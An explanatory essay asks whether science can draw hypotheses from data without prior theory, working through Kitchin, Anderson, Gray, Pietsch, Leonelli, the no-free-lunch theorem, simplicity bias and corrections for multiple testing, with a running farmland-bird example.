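# Can science draw its hypotheses from data without prior theory, and where does that approach fail?

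## What does it mean for a hypothesis to be "born from the data"?

A theory is a general account of how something works that applies beyond the cases it was built from. A hypothesis is a proposed answer to one question, stated so that observations could count against it. Textbooks recommend that both come before the data, with a researcher deriving a hypothesis from theory and then designing an experiment or a survey to test it. *Hypothesis-Limited Research*, a 1999 editorial in the journal *Genome Research*, says students learn to regard this as the proper way to do science. In the debate over large data sets, this approach is called knowledge-driven science.

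It has become practical to collect data first and look for hypotheses in it afterwards. Satellites, gene sequencers and volunteers with phones record far more than anyone would gather for a single question, and computers can search the records for patterns. Some people who work with such data want this search to supply hypotheses for later testing. Others have said that it makes both hypotheses and theory unnecessary.

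The phrase "born from the data" comes from the study of biodiversity. In *Data-Intensive Science*, Kelling, Hochachka and colleagues (2009) argued that ecologists need a data-driven approach because ecological systems are so complex, especially over large areas and long periods. They proposed to pool records from many sources, fit models to them and look in the models for patterns that nobody would otherwise notice. They contrasted this with the older practice, in which hypotheses are born from theory. Their abstract, though, describes the patterns as born from the data. An ecologist then forms a hypothesis by asking what process could have produced the pattern, and the hypothesis still has to be tested by experiment. People who apply the phrase directly to hypotheses can easily miss the step between pattern and hypothesis.

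The idea is much older than computers. In 1620, Francis Bacon told anyone investigating heat to list cases where heat is present, similar cases where it is absent and cases where it varies, and then to strike out every candidate cause that fails to match the lists. The standard objection, also an old one, is that nobody can simply observe, because an observer needs a question to know what to write down. Karl Popper used to make the point by telling his students to observe and take notes, and waiting for them to ask what he wanted observed. Kell (2004), a *BioEssays* paper written with Stephen Oliver, opens with a biologist who disagreed, and who said that his early work tracing the descent of a worm's cells had not required him to ask a question. His example weakens Popper's objection only slightly, because he may have had no hypothesis but had still decided to record cell divisions. Kell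 did not want to abolish hypotheses. The paper describes many fields as "data-rich but hypothesis-poor" and suggests that automated analysis could help supply the missing hypotheses.

### Reasoning from a bird count

Suppose, for example, that volunteers have counted one species of farmland bird in 100 counties for ten years. The counts fell in 45 of the 50 counties where farmers sprayed the most insecticide, but in only 10 of the other 50.

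Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Suppose an ecologist holds that any bird species that feeds its chicks on insects will decline wherever spraying removes the insects. If one such species lives in a county where spraying has removed the insects, it follows that the species will decline there. Knowledge-driven science begins with a deduction like this one, which researchers then test by counting the birds.

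*Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes induction as inference that appeals only to observed frequencies. For example, counts fell in 45 of 50 heavily sprayed counties, so they have probably fallen in the next one too. This conclusion could be false, and it contains no claim about insects or chicks.

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, without proof that the hypothesis is right. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term, and *Peirce on Abduction*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on his work, gives his pattern in three lines. Someone observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Here the surprising fact is the steep fall in the sprayed counties, and the hypothesis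 is that the chicks are starving. Many philosophers now use the word for a stronger inference, which counts being the best available explanation as evidence that a hypothesis is true, but this section uses Peirce's sense. Peirce left the testing to deduction and induction. Deduction works out what else should be true, for instance that chicks in sprayed counties weigh less than chicks elsewhere, and induction assesses the hypothesis by how many of these consequences hold up.

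One more fact can overturn an abduction. Perhaps the farmers who spray the most also pulled up their hedges, and the birds lost their nesting sites. Or the number of birds may not have fallen, and only the counting changed. Duke University's *Lane Scher on eBird and the Breeding Bird Survey* describes how this can happen with eBird, a project that collects sightings from the public. Coverage varies from place to place, observers put in different amounts of effort, and many of them are novices. The Breeding Bird Survey avoids some of these problems by repeating a structured count every year. Experiments would be better still, but *Taking a 'Big Data' Approach to Data Quality in a Citizen Science Project* (Kelling, Fink and colleagues, 2015) points out that for many species nobody can run them over the areas and periods that matter for a whole population. Volunteers can cover those areas and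 periods, but the data they collect are noisy.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a deeper difficulty in 1958. The hypothesis already appears in the second line of Peirce's pattern, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts. The pattern therefore cannot be where the new idea comes from. At most it helps to decide which ideas deserve a test. In the bird records, a computer can find that spraying and counts go together because there is a column for each. But the records have no column for hungry chicks, so that idea has to come from someone who knows what the birds eat.

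A defender of data-first research could fairly reply that "Counts fall where spraying is heavy" is already a general statement that data from new counties could refute, and that a search through the records can produce it without anyone thinking about chicks. Whether data alone can yield a hypothesis therefore depends partly on how much a hypothesis has to explain. Data alone are often enough if it only has to state a testable regularity, but if it has to name a mechanism, the records in this example do not contain one.

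Theory also affects which facts look surprising. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an unseen eighth planet as the cause, and observers soon found Neptune. Without Newton's theory, astronomers would have had no reason to find the positions of Uranus odd.

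### What a test on held-back data measures

Researchers now do much of the searching with machine learning. A machine-learning model is, roughly, a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a program sets using examples called the training data. In the bird case, each example would pair a description of a place and date (crops, temperature, spraying, how long the volunteer watched) with the number of birds seen. The program compares the model's predicted counts with the observed ones, adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

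A flexible enough model can fit its training data by memorising chance details, such as a volunteer doing well one morning by luck. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Scientific Research and Big Data* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that success in finding patterns in one data set does not guarantee success on another. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as test data and score the finished model on them. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different test data. They might split the records into five parts, then train on four and test on the fifth, rotating until each part has been the test data once.

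Let P be the whole process that produced the records: which places and dates people visited, who was watching, and what counts resulted. If the test data are a random sample of those records, the model's average error on them estimates its average error on further records from P. If someone uses the model under a different process, Q, the test score doesn't show how far Q differs from P or how the difference affects the error. This difference between the conditions a model was fitted on and those in which people use it is called distribution shift.

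The shift may be in the inputs, such as a summer hotter than any in the records, where no example constrained the model's formula. Or the inputs may look familiar while their relationship to the outcome has changed. If farmers switch to an insecticide that spares the insects the chicks eat, the same amount of spraying no longer goes with a decline. A random test sample will reveal neither problem, because it comes from the same summers and the same insecticide as the training data. Holding back the latest years, or a whole region, is a harder and better test, but it can only reveal kinds of change that have already happened somewhere in the records.

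More data helps only if it covers the new conditions. In a discussion under *big data needs big model*, a commenter suggested that big data removes the need to worry about sampling, and Gelman (2014) replied that one can have all the data for 2013 and still want to predict what people will do in 2014. The problem is often worse in the sciences. Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues (2016) note in *Theory-guided Data Science* that scientific problems tend to combine many variables with few representative examples, and that the relationships change over time. A spurious relationship can then fit both the training and test data well, even after cross-validation, but fail on other data.

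A theory can be wrong, but it lets us predict what will happen under conditions that nobody has recorded. Someone who believes the chicks are starving will expect the decline to stop once farmers use the insect-sparing product, while someone who has only the correlation between spraying and counts will expect it to continue.

### Three claims about data

People who say that data can do without theory may mean any of several things.

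The most modest claim is that data can suggest hypotheses. Kell makes this claim, as do Kelling and colleagues. It doesn't change the rest of science, since someone still has to test what the data suggest. A few good examples are enough to establish it.

A much stronger claim, the end-of-theory view, is that enough data and computing make hypotheses, models and causal explanation unnecessary. The geographer Rob Kitchin calls this view empiricism and rejects it in favour of what he calls data-driven science, in which theory guides the search and the findings are then tested. Supporters of the end-of-theory view have to show that scientists lose nothing when they stop testing and explaining, and a few good examples would not be enough to show that.

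A separate claim is that prediction can solve a practical problem without explanation. An airport may want to know on which nights flocks will cross its runways. A purely predictive method is fitted to past data and includes no account of the mechanism. If it predicts those nights correctly, the airport has what it needs. Luís Bettencourt, a physicist who studies cities, accepts a claim of this kind where measurement and correction are fast compared with the problem. But a conservation agency that wants to reverse the farmland bird's decline has to choose between restricting the insecticide and replanting the hedges, and it can't work out which to do from a good forecast of next year's counts. Either choice will also change the conditions under which the forecast was accurate.

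### Anderson's essay and Gray's talk

*The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), published in *Wired* on 23 June 2008, made the strong claim famous. Anderson, then the magazine's editor in chief, starts with Google, which ranked web pages by counting the links to them, with no account of why one page is better than another. It also translated between languages without knowing them and matched advertisements to pages without a theory of advertising. He then turns to research: "The big target here isn't advertising, though. It's science." He grants that scientists insist on a mechanism because a correlation may be a coincidence. But he argues that their models are always flawed, that the experiments needed to test theories in physics have become too expensive, and that the more biologists learn, the further they get from a model that explains it all. With petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million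 gigabytes), he writes, "Correlation is enough."

Google's successes are good evidence that prediction can solve practical problems without explanation. Those tasks required only a usable answer, and users kept showing the company whether it had given one. The argument then concludes that a science that aims to explain can stop explaining, which does not follow. The complaint about flawed models shows that good theories are hard to find, but it is not evidence that correlations can replace them.

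Anderson's one developed example from science is the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and later from the air and found thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms. Anderson writes that Venter could say almost nothing about them, since all he had for each was a sequence unlike any other in the database. The example shows clearly that data can turn up something nobody had predicted, but it is a weak case of science without theory, because reading an unmatched sequence as a new species requires knowing that organisms carry DNA and that species differ in it. Anderson's suggestion that Venter could guess how the organisms live from similar sequences also relies on biology.

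Peter Norvig, Google's research director, denies making the remark that the essay attributes to him, that all models are wrong "and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, he writes, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." His point had been that a computer can often learn a model from data faster than a person can work one out, and a learned model is still a model. Even using 513 heads in 1,000 coin tosses to forecast about 51 percent heads requires assuming that the future will resemble the past. Norvig adds that Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction," so Anderson may never have held the view that people attribute to him. But Andrews (2024), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, finds that many people still believe machine learning allows induction free of theory, and argues that this belief harms the research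 that relies on it.

The other founding text, calmer in tone, is a talk that the computer scientist Jim Gray of Microsoft gave to a board of the US National Research Council on 11 January 2007. Hey, Tansley and Tolle (2009) published an edited transcript in *The Fourth Paradigm*. Gray divided the history of science into four paradigms, or ways of working. A thousand years ago, science was empirical and described what people saw. In the last few hundred years it acquired a theoretical branch, with Kepler's laws, Newton's laws of motion and Maxwell's equations. A third, computational branch began when many theoretical models grew too complicated to solve on paper and scientists started simulating them on computers. In the fourth paradigm, data exploration, instruments or simulations produce the data, software processes and stores them, and scientists look at them only near the end.

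Gray wrote on his slide that data exploration will "unify theory, experiment, and simulation", and he spent most of his talk calling for better tools to capture, look after and analyse data. It is therefore somewhat unfair to group him with Anderson, as philosophers sometimes do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites both when it introduces the phrase "the end of theory". Gordon Bell, who wrote the foreword to Hey and colleagues' book, expects the new archives to produce many new theories, much as Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's catalogue of observations. Bell doubts that what works in business will carry over easily to research, because a few numbers or a name can describe a product but not a scientific discipline. He also reports that Gray's method for designing a scientific database begins with the 20 most important questions that the scientists want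 it to answer.

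## What does Kitchin accept and what does he reject?

In *Big Data, new epistemologies and paradigm shifts*, Kitchin (2014) concluded that large data sets change how researchers come to know things but do not make theory unnecessary.

Kitchin uses "big data" to mean large data sets that arrive continuously, aim to cover everybody, record fine detail and share fields that let analysts join one data set to another. A national census is large but doesn't qualify, because it takes place every five or ten years and asks 30 or 40 fixed questions. Phone records, shop transactions and sensor readings are typical examples. Much of this material is a by-product of another activity, so nobody gathered it with a research question in mind. Analysts can run hundreds of algorithms on it and keep whichever performs best, whereas earlier analysts chose one method based on what they knew about the problem.

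### A search through old receipts

Kitchin notes that most examples given for the end-of-theory view come from marketing and retail. In one, a retail chain searched 12 years of purchases for products that tended to be bought together, without first guessing which ones they would be. The chain rearranged some of its products to suit the correlations it found, and revenue per shopping cart rose by 16 percent in the first month's trial. Kitchin took the case from a 2012 blog post by Jill Dyche for *Harvard Business Review*.

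The case is good evidence that a search can turn up something useful without a hypothesis about any particular product. But the chain still used a hypothesis, that putting H beside A would raise sales, and tested it in the month's trial. Kitchin mentions no comparison with shops that kept the old layout, so the season or the novelty may explain part of the rise. He also doesn't say whether the gain lasted or why those products went together, which the chain would want to know before copying the layout in another country.

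The size of the gain was probably unusual too. When McKinsey Quarterly surveyed leaders of companies committed to big data, three-quarters reported that revenue or costs had improved by less than 1 percent, although the article adds that companies may overlook many small gains.

### Four ideas and Kitchin's replies

Kitchin finds four ideas in the end-of-theory view and calls all of them fallacious.

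Kitchin rejects the claim that big data can capture a whole domain in full detail. He argues that any data set is still a sample, and that its contents depend on the technology, platform, categories and regulations involved. In *The ethics of smart cities and urban science*, Kitchin (2016) gives London's Oyster travel cards as an example of big data. The system records every tap in and out of the Underground, but it leaves out everyone who walked or cycled. That gap hardly matters to an engineer planning train times, but it would seriously distort a study of how Londoners get around.

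Supporters of the view also hold that nobody needs a theory, model or hypothesis beforehand. Kitchin answers that people design systems to capture certain kinds of data, that scientists developed and tested the algorithms, and that analysts draw on their training and earlier findings. All of this is true, but it doesn't show that analysts need a theory of the subject they are studying. The mathematics behind a basket search is a theory about statistics, not shopping, so the retail chain could accept all of Kitchin's points and still maintain that it needed no theory of why people buy what they buy.

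Kitchin also rejects the idea that data speak for themselves, free of human bias, and that any pattern in them is meaningful. He quotes the geographer Peter Gould, who wrote in 1981 that "inanimate data can never speak for themselves" because we always bring some framework to them. Kitchin's statistical objection is stronger. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products, which makes 499,500 possible pairs. Even if customers chose each product independently, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated pairs would report about 5,000 links. Kitchin calls searching for every association "data dredging".

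Kitchin also warns against the ecological fallacy, which is mistaking a fact about a group for a fact about its members. In *Critical Data Studies* (2025), an A-to-Z guide to the field, he gives the example of scores of 95, 90, 10 and 5, which average 50 even though nobody scored close to 50.

The last idea is that anyone who can read a statistic or a chart can interpret the results. Kitchin calls this a conceit of some computer scientists and physicists, including physicists who study cities. He quotes the data scientist Jake Porway, who says that people in his field can explain the "what" of data but should rarely touch the "why" in subjects they don't know. Kitchin's objection is weaker than the word "fallacious" suggests. He accepts that people can interpret data without knowing the subject, but says their interpretations are likely to be "anaemic or unhelpful". Outsiders may therefore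 sometimes get it right, and he doesn't estimate how often.

Kitchin also says the view is popular because it helps vendors sell products, since they can promise companies profitable knowledge without the expense of scientists. One software firm, Ayasdi, claimed that its product discovered insights without anyone asking a question and had removed human bias from data mining. Kitchin is probably right about the motive, but a claim that helps sellers can still be true, so the case against it has to rest on his other arguments.

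### The method he prefers

In Kitchin's account of data-driven science, researchers still test hypotheses but arrive at them differently. In an interview with the sociologist Mark Carrigan, he described data-driven science as a new stage between the start of a project and the testing.

Researchers first decide what data to collect or reuse, relying on theory and experience to judge which instruments and samples will be informative. They choose data-mining techniques on similar grounds rather than trying them all. The search usually returns more patterns than they can follow up, so specialists discard those that look trivial or absurd and keep those that seem most promising. The researchers then form hypotheses from the remaining patterns, deduce what else should be true and test it.

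In the farmland bird example from the previous section, ecologists would record crops, hedges and spraying because they know roughly what such birds need. They would choose a model that allows for some volunteers watching longer than others. Suppose the search finds that bird counts fall where spraying is heavy, and also where the county has a long name. The ecologists would disregard the link with county names, propose that spraying leaves chicks without enough food, and weigh chicks to test this.

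Kitchin says that researchers make these choices by abduction, a word he uses more loosely than Peirce, who applied it only to hypotheses. In the 2014 paper, Kitchin applies it mainly to decisions about method, where researchers can't prove which way of gathering data is best and so choose one that makes sense given what they know. He adds that scientists also commonly use abduction to form hypotheses. His 2025 guide emphasises hypotheses over the choice of methods. In the looser sense, abduction is hard to tell apart from informed judgement, and the word no longer refers specifically to thinking up a hypothesis.

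Kitchin quotes Kelling and colleagues' phrase "born from the data" twice, first in his introduction to describe the aim of the new analytics in general, and later to describe the hypotheses and insights sought in data-driven science. He qualifies it almost at once, writing that the search takes place within "a highly evolved theoretical domain" and that its findings must still be tested deductively. Quoting the phrase as Kitchin's view without that qualification attributes to him a position close to the one he was attacking.

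Kitchin expects data-driven science to prevail in the natural sciences, and thinks it makes little sense to use only the older, knowledge-driven method now that data are plentiful. He reports that advocates of data-driven science say it can find things the older method would miss, and can model entire systems where the older method models their parts. His main illustration is environmental research, in which scientists would combine data from weather stations, satellites, stream gauges, soil cores and volunteers, and look for links between air, water, soil and living things. These are hopes for the future, and Kitchin does not name a hypothesis that came out of such a search and then passed a test. He makes a good case that data-driven science is easier to defend than the end-of-theory view, but offers very little evidence that it does better than knowledge-driven science.

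### Why he expects less in the social sciences and humanities

Kitchin doubts that big data will produce a new dominant method in the study of people. Social scientists lack the broad agreement that natural scientists have on how to test a claim. Some are positivists, who measure observable facts and look for general laws. Many others, especially in human geography and sociology, have moved away from this approach over the past half century because they object that it leaves out politics, culture, and what people believe and value. Positivists are rare in the humanities.

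He also thinks that for many questions the right data will never exist. His example is a map of the languages people tweet in across a city. The map may show where ethnic communities cluster, but it doesn't explain who these people are, why they live there or what effects the clustering has. Nobody designed geotagged tweets to answer such questions. To answer them, a researcher needs social theory and almost certainly other data.

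This example doesn't separate the social sciences from other sciences as clearly as Kitchin needs, because a map of bird counts is also only a starting point. His appeal to meaning and values is more convincing. An ecologist can weigh chicks to find out whether they are starving, but there may be no measurement that would settle what a neighbourhood means to its residents or how a city ought to treat them.

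Literary scholars have had a similar argument over "distant reading", in which a computer counts and charts features of thousands of books. One critic, Stephen Marche, complains that algorithms treat all literature as the same. Kitchin sees less conflict here than in the social sciences, because most digital humanists use the counts to describe texts and still value close reading. Computational social scientists, by contrast, want models that explain and predict human life, and their critics doubt that models can do this. In a summary of the paper published the same year, Kitchin predicted that big data would add to traditional small studies without fully replacing them.

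For social research, Kitchin proposes a method that is "situated" and "reflexive". Researchers would still use statistics and models, but they would be open about their own standpoint, their funders' aims, how the data were produced, and how the choice of method affects the result. He borrows this from radical statistics and from critical GIS, a branch of digital mapping that takes politics into account. Someone working on the map of tweets would point out that it includes only people who use Twitter and share their location, and might then interview residents.

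That would be a good way to catch a biased sample. It would help less in choosing between hypotheses, because two researchers can be equally frank about themselves and still disagree about why the communities cluster. Kitchin calls his discussion tentative.

He has kept to this position since. In his 2016 paper, he found both empiricism and data-driven science in research on cities, with a preference for the second. He asked researchers to keep their scientific methods while also valuing knowledge that people gain from practice and deliberation. He told Carrigan that empiricism was an "intellectual cul-de-sac" and doubted that many serious scientists would accept it. That is hard to reconcile with his 2014 paper, where he wrote that its ideas had taken root in data science and other sciences. In his 2025 guide, he still asks for "reflexive and situated knowledges". Furman (2026) observes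 in *Rob Kitchin, Critical Data Studies* that the guide is a reference work with 413 entries and not a sustained argument. It therefore confirms Kitchin's position without arguing for it again.

### If theory guides every step, what do the data contribute?

A hypothesis is "born from the data" in the strong sense if no theory of any kind goes into finding it. In the weak sense, theory may affect what researchers record and how they search, but nobody has that hypothesis in mind beforehand.

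Kitchin's objections count against the strong reading but not the weak one, which his own method depends on. The weak reading may amount to very little, though. If ecologists chose the measurements, the model and the patterns worth pursuing, perhaps the hypothesis came from them rather than from the data.

How much a hypothesis owes to the data depends on how many possible answers the researchers left open. Suppose ecologists record 40 features of each county because theory suggests that any of them might matter. Those features form 780 pairs. If a search through all the pairs finds one that nobody had thought about, the resulting hypothesis owes a good deal to the data, even though people chose the 40 features. If the ecologists record only spraying and bird counts because they already suspect that spraying affects the birds, they are only using the data to test an idea that came from theory.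 Most research lies somewhere between these cases.

On this view, the riskiest step in Kitchin's method is discarding patterns that look absurd to specialists. The specialists will usually be right, as with the long county names. But a pattern can also look absurd because the accepted theory is wrong, and specialists who rely on that theory would then discard the result that could correct it.

### Pietsch's defence of induction

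The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, in *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science* (2015), agrees that a science with no theory at all is "absurd". But he thinks critics who stop there miss a real change. He distinguishes two ways research can depend on theory. External dependence concerns how researchers frame the question, including which variables they record. Internal dependence means assuming in advance how those variables are connected. Pietsch argues that some widely used algorithms require a lot of external theory but very little internal theory.

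One of his examples is the classification tree. Given records of many cases, a program looks for the feature that best separates those with some outcome from those without it. It measures uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of cases with the outcome. H is 1 bit when the cases split evenly and 0 when they are all alike. In the bird example, counts fell in 55 of the 100 counties, so H is about 0.99 bits. Splitting the counties by spraying, with 45 declines on one side and 10 on the other, brings the average uncertainty down to about 0.60 bits. If no other feature lowers it further, the program splits on spraying, and then repeats the search inside each group. It ends with a rule such as "counts fall where spraying is heavy and the hedges are gone". Nobody told the program that spraying mattered, or that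 it mattered together with hedges.

His other example is about the shape of a relationship. In ordinary linear regression, a researcher assumes the data follow a straight line, y = ax + b, and the program finds a and b. In locally weighted regression, the program fits a separate line for each prediction and gives nearby observations more weight, so the overall curve can take almost any shape. The researcher still has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, but can largely do so by cross-validation.

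Pietsch traces both techniques to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two counties are alike in every relevant respect except that farmers spray in one of them, and the birds decline only there, then the spraying made the difference. Before researchers can apply this method to recorded data, they must know which features might matter and have good reason to think their categories suit the question. They must also be able to assume that everything relevant outside the records stayed the same, and they need enough cases to cover all the relevant combinations.

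These demands are hard to meet, because ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 combinations, and 100 counties could not cover them if every combination mattered. Pietsch admits that researchers rarely have all this knowledge. Recording more features makes it more likely that they include the true cause, but it also produces more accidental correlations, which only more cases can reduce. Still, his distinction answers Kitchin's point about designed systems and tested algorithms, because the theory in those is external. Pietsch also takes up the philosopher Kenneth Waters's distinction between theory informing an experiment and theory directing it. In exploratory experiments theory only informs, which is close to the weak reading.

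Kitchin thinks an inductive search yields hypotheses that still need a test, while Pietsch thinks it can identify causes under the right conditions. Galli (2023) objected that the same data can fit several different causal stories. Replying in *Big Data and Causation*, Pietsch accepts this but says the stories will have the same implications for what can be predicted and changed, as long as background conditions stay fixed.

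Pietsch imagines a visitor from another planet who sees that whenever the street is wet, Anna is wearing her raincoat. Rain causes both, but if Anna is always outdoors and only rain wets the street, the visitor cannot tell this from the records. Pietsch accepts the odd consequence that, against this background, a change in whether the street is wet must change whether Anna wears her raincoat. Wetting the street with a hose would not refute him, because the hose was not part of the background. This is consistent, but the visitor's knowledge fails as soon as someone does something new, and people often want to know about causes in order to do something new.

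The reply also assumes strict determinism, under which a single exception rules out a causal link. Five heavily sprayed counties had no decline, so under this assumption spraying alone could not be the cause, and researchers would have to find what was different about those five. Pietsch said in 2015 that extending the method to statistical relationships would be straightforward, and he would need that extension for data like these.

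### Theory in the labels

Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who studies how biologists share data, finds theory in the labelling of data, which Pietsch's account covers only briefly. To combine results from many laboratories, biologists have to retrieve them from databases, and somebody has to choose the keywords that describe them. *The challenges of big data biology* (2019) describes lively debates at the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, over how to define words such as "pathogen" and "metabolism". The choice affects which results appear together in a search and how people interpret them. Leonelli concludes that the networks of concepts in such vocabularies are themselves theories.

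That may be too strong as a general rule. A column of dates commits its users to hardly anything, unlike a definition of metabolism, which commits them to a view of which processes belong together. Even so, the argument is a problem for Pietsch, whose method needs suitable categories before the search begins. In much of biology, working out the categories is a large part of the research, and biologists revise them as they learn more.

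Leonelli writes that researchers in big data biology draw on existing theories, but that these theories don't determine what they find, so her view too is compatible with the weak reading. In her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she is sceptical of attempts to match big data with a single kind of reasoning. Her scepticism counts against both Pietsch's reliance on Mill and Kitchin's tidy order of search, hypothesis and test. She quotes Kevin Elliott and colleagues, who argue that hypothesis-driven and data-intensive work often intertwine in practice.

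Large language models are a harder case for anyone who thinks the theory is in the labels, because their initial training needs no human labelling. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, describes how a program hides words in a huge body of text and trains the model to predict them. He argues that the designers make assumptions about the process of inference, such as how many layers the model has, but none about language itself. His own description casts some doubt on this, because the models use a mechanism called attention to connect words that are far apart, and he notes that such connections are common in natural language. A design that suits this feature builds in at least a weak assumption about language, though much less than a grammar.

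## Can anything be learned from data without assumptions?

Kitchin and Pietsch disagree about how much theory a search through data needs, but both think it needs some assumptions. Part of the reason is mathematical, because any learning method requires some, whatever the subject.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over every pattern the world might contain. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. These features give eight kinds of bowl, written 000 to 111, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.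 Each kind is either tasty or not, so 2⁸ = 256 rules could connect the features to the taste.

Suppose this person has tried every kind except 110 and 111, and none of the six was tasty. Four of the 256 rules still fit. One learning method predicts that the remaining two kinds won't be tasty either, while a contrary one predicts that both will be.

| What is true of 110 and 111 | Error if the method predicts "neither is tasty" | Error if it predicts "both are tasty" |
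|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Only 110 is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only 111 is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any other pair of predictions also averages 1/2, and so does any method, whatever the results from the first six bowls. Wolpert's general version allows for noisy data and far more features, but it still counts only errors on cases outside the training data and gives every possible rule the same weight.

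Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a scientist who uses cross-validation to pick the method with the lowest error on held-back data, and a colleague who deliberately picks the one with the highest. On average over all possible rules, the two do equally well. This looks absurd, and Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct a rule under which the colleague does better. He applies the same reasoning to physics. Two universes could have produced identical experimental results so far and differ in every experiment still to come, and their inhabitants could not work out from existing data which one they were in. David Hume raised essentially this problem about induction in the eighteenth century.

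Critics have mainly objected to the equal weights. If every rule is equally likely, the next kind of bowl is always a fifty-fifty guess, however many kinds one has tried. The theorem would then show only that all methods are equally good in a world where nobody can learn anything. Wolpert replies that he uses equal weights as a mathematical device and does not recommend believing in them. He argues that anyone who prefers a method has to say which rules are more likely, not just that some are, since unequal weights could just as well favour the opposite method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no reason to start from equal weights either, and that the burden of proof is his.

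They seem to be right about that, but a weaker result still holds, and it doesn't depend on averaging. For any method that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Expecting the pattern to continue, for example, fails completely if both of the remaining kinds of oatmeal are tasty. Every method therefore has to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many, and computer scientists call these preferences its inductive bias. So learning requires some assumptions, but this result doesn't show that they must be a theory of the subject being studied.

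### Is a preference for simple patterns enough?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that one very general bias is enough for most purposes, because most real data are simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. Fewer than one in 500 strings of any given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Weighting every possible data set equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on data with no pattern.

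Real data sets are different. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the outcomes recorded in a range of tables and image collections, most of them shrank a great deal. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into images, with one pixel for each column, and gave them to a small network designed for photographs. The network predicted well, even though its design was quite wrong for the task because neighbouring pixels in such images have no special connection. Language models also favour simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and GPT-2 tended to produce simple sequences even before training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends "soft inductive biases", meaning a flexible model with a mild preference for simpler solutions that fit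 the data.

These results are good evidence that one broad bias can serve many subjects. They are a less convincing answer to Hume, because using them this way means reasoning from data sets that people have studied to ones that nobody has. People are also more likely to publish a data set if it contains something to predict. Wolpert objects that earlier arguments of this type start from weights favouring short programs and then show that certain methods do well under those weights, which is consistent with his theorem.

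A short description can also be wrong about what lies behind the data. In *Kolmogorov Complexity as a Hidden Factor of Scientific Discourse* (2013), the mathematician Yuri Manin divides scientific theories into short laws and the observations those laws need as input, which can be of unlimited length. He counts both Ptolemy's circles and Newton's laws as short descriptions. Ptolemy's system predicted where the planets would appear but did not explain why they moved. The next section covers whether networks trained on planetary orbits do any better.

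For some tasks, a preference for simple patterns makes even prediction worse. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the activation function, a small formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, gives networks much of their preference for simple patterns. The researchers had a program find a new function for each data set by trying candidates on held-back examples. The new functions hardly helped networks sort images into categories. They clearly helped when the network had to give a handwritten digit's value as a number, because they made more complicated patterns easier to learn. On 16 real-world tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. In a table, moving from Friday to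 Saturday can change the outcome abruptly, whereas two nearly identical photographs usually show the same thing.

A defender of data-first research could fairly point out that nobody told the program about weekdays, so here the bias came from the data. But to find a good bias, the program still had to assume that new cases would resemble the held-back ones, though this is a much weaker assumption than a theory of the subject.

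Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that anyone needs a general claim that the world is simple. They observe that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules supplied by the user. Mathematicians can prove that, with enough data from the same source, such a method will do nearly as well as the best candidate in the set. This is why it makes sense to choose the candidate with the lowest error on held-back data rather than the highest. The set may not contain a good candidate, so the user has to defend the choice of set for the problem at hand. For the farmland birds, the assumption might be as modest as "counties with similar farming have similar counts".

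### Patterns that arise by luck

A method with a suitable bias can still find patterns that arise only by chance. In the earlier example of a shop whose customers choose each of 1,000 products independently, testing every pair of products at the conventional 5 percent significance level would falsely flag about 25,000 of the 499,500 pairs as related.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. An unrelated pair then passes by chance only about once in ten million tests, and the chance of even one false link in the whole search is at most 5 percent. Real but weak links will usually fail too, a disadvantage that geneticists accept when they search whole genomes. Less strict methods allow some false links but are designed to keep them to a small share of those reported.

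Researchers can also test the findings on fresh data. If they retest all 25,000 false links at the 5 percent level, about 1,250 will pass again, so they still need a correction. The correction can be much less strict if they retest only the 20 strongest links. They can then test each at 0.25 percent and have at most a 5 percent chance of accepting any false link. This works only if the fresh data played no part in choosing the 20.

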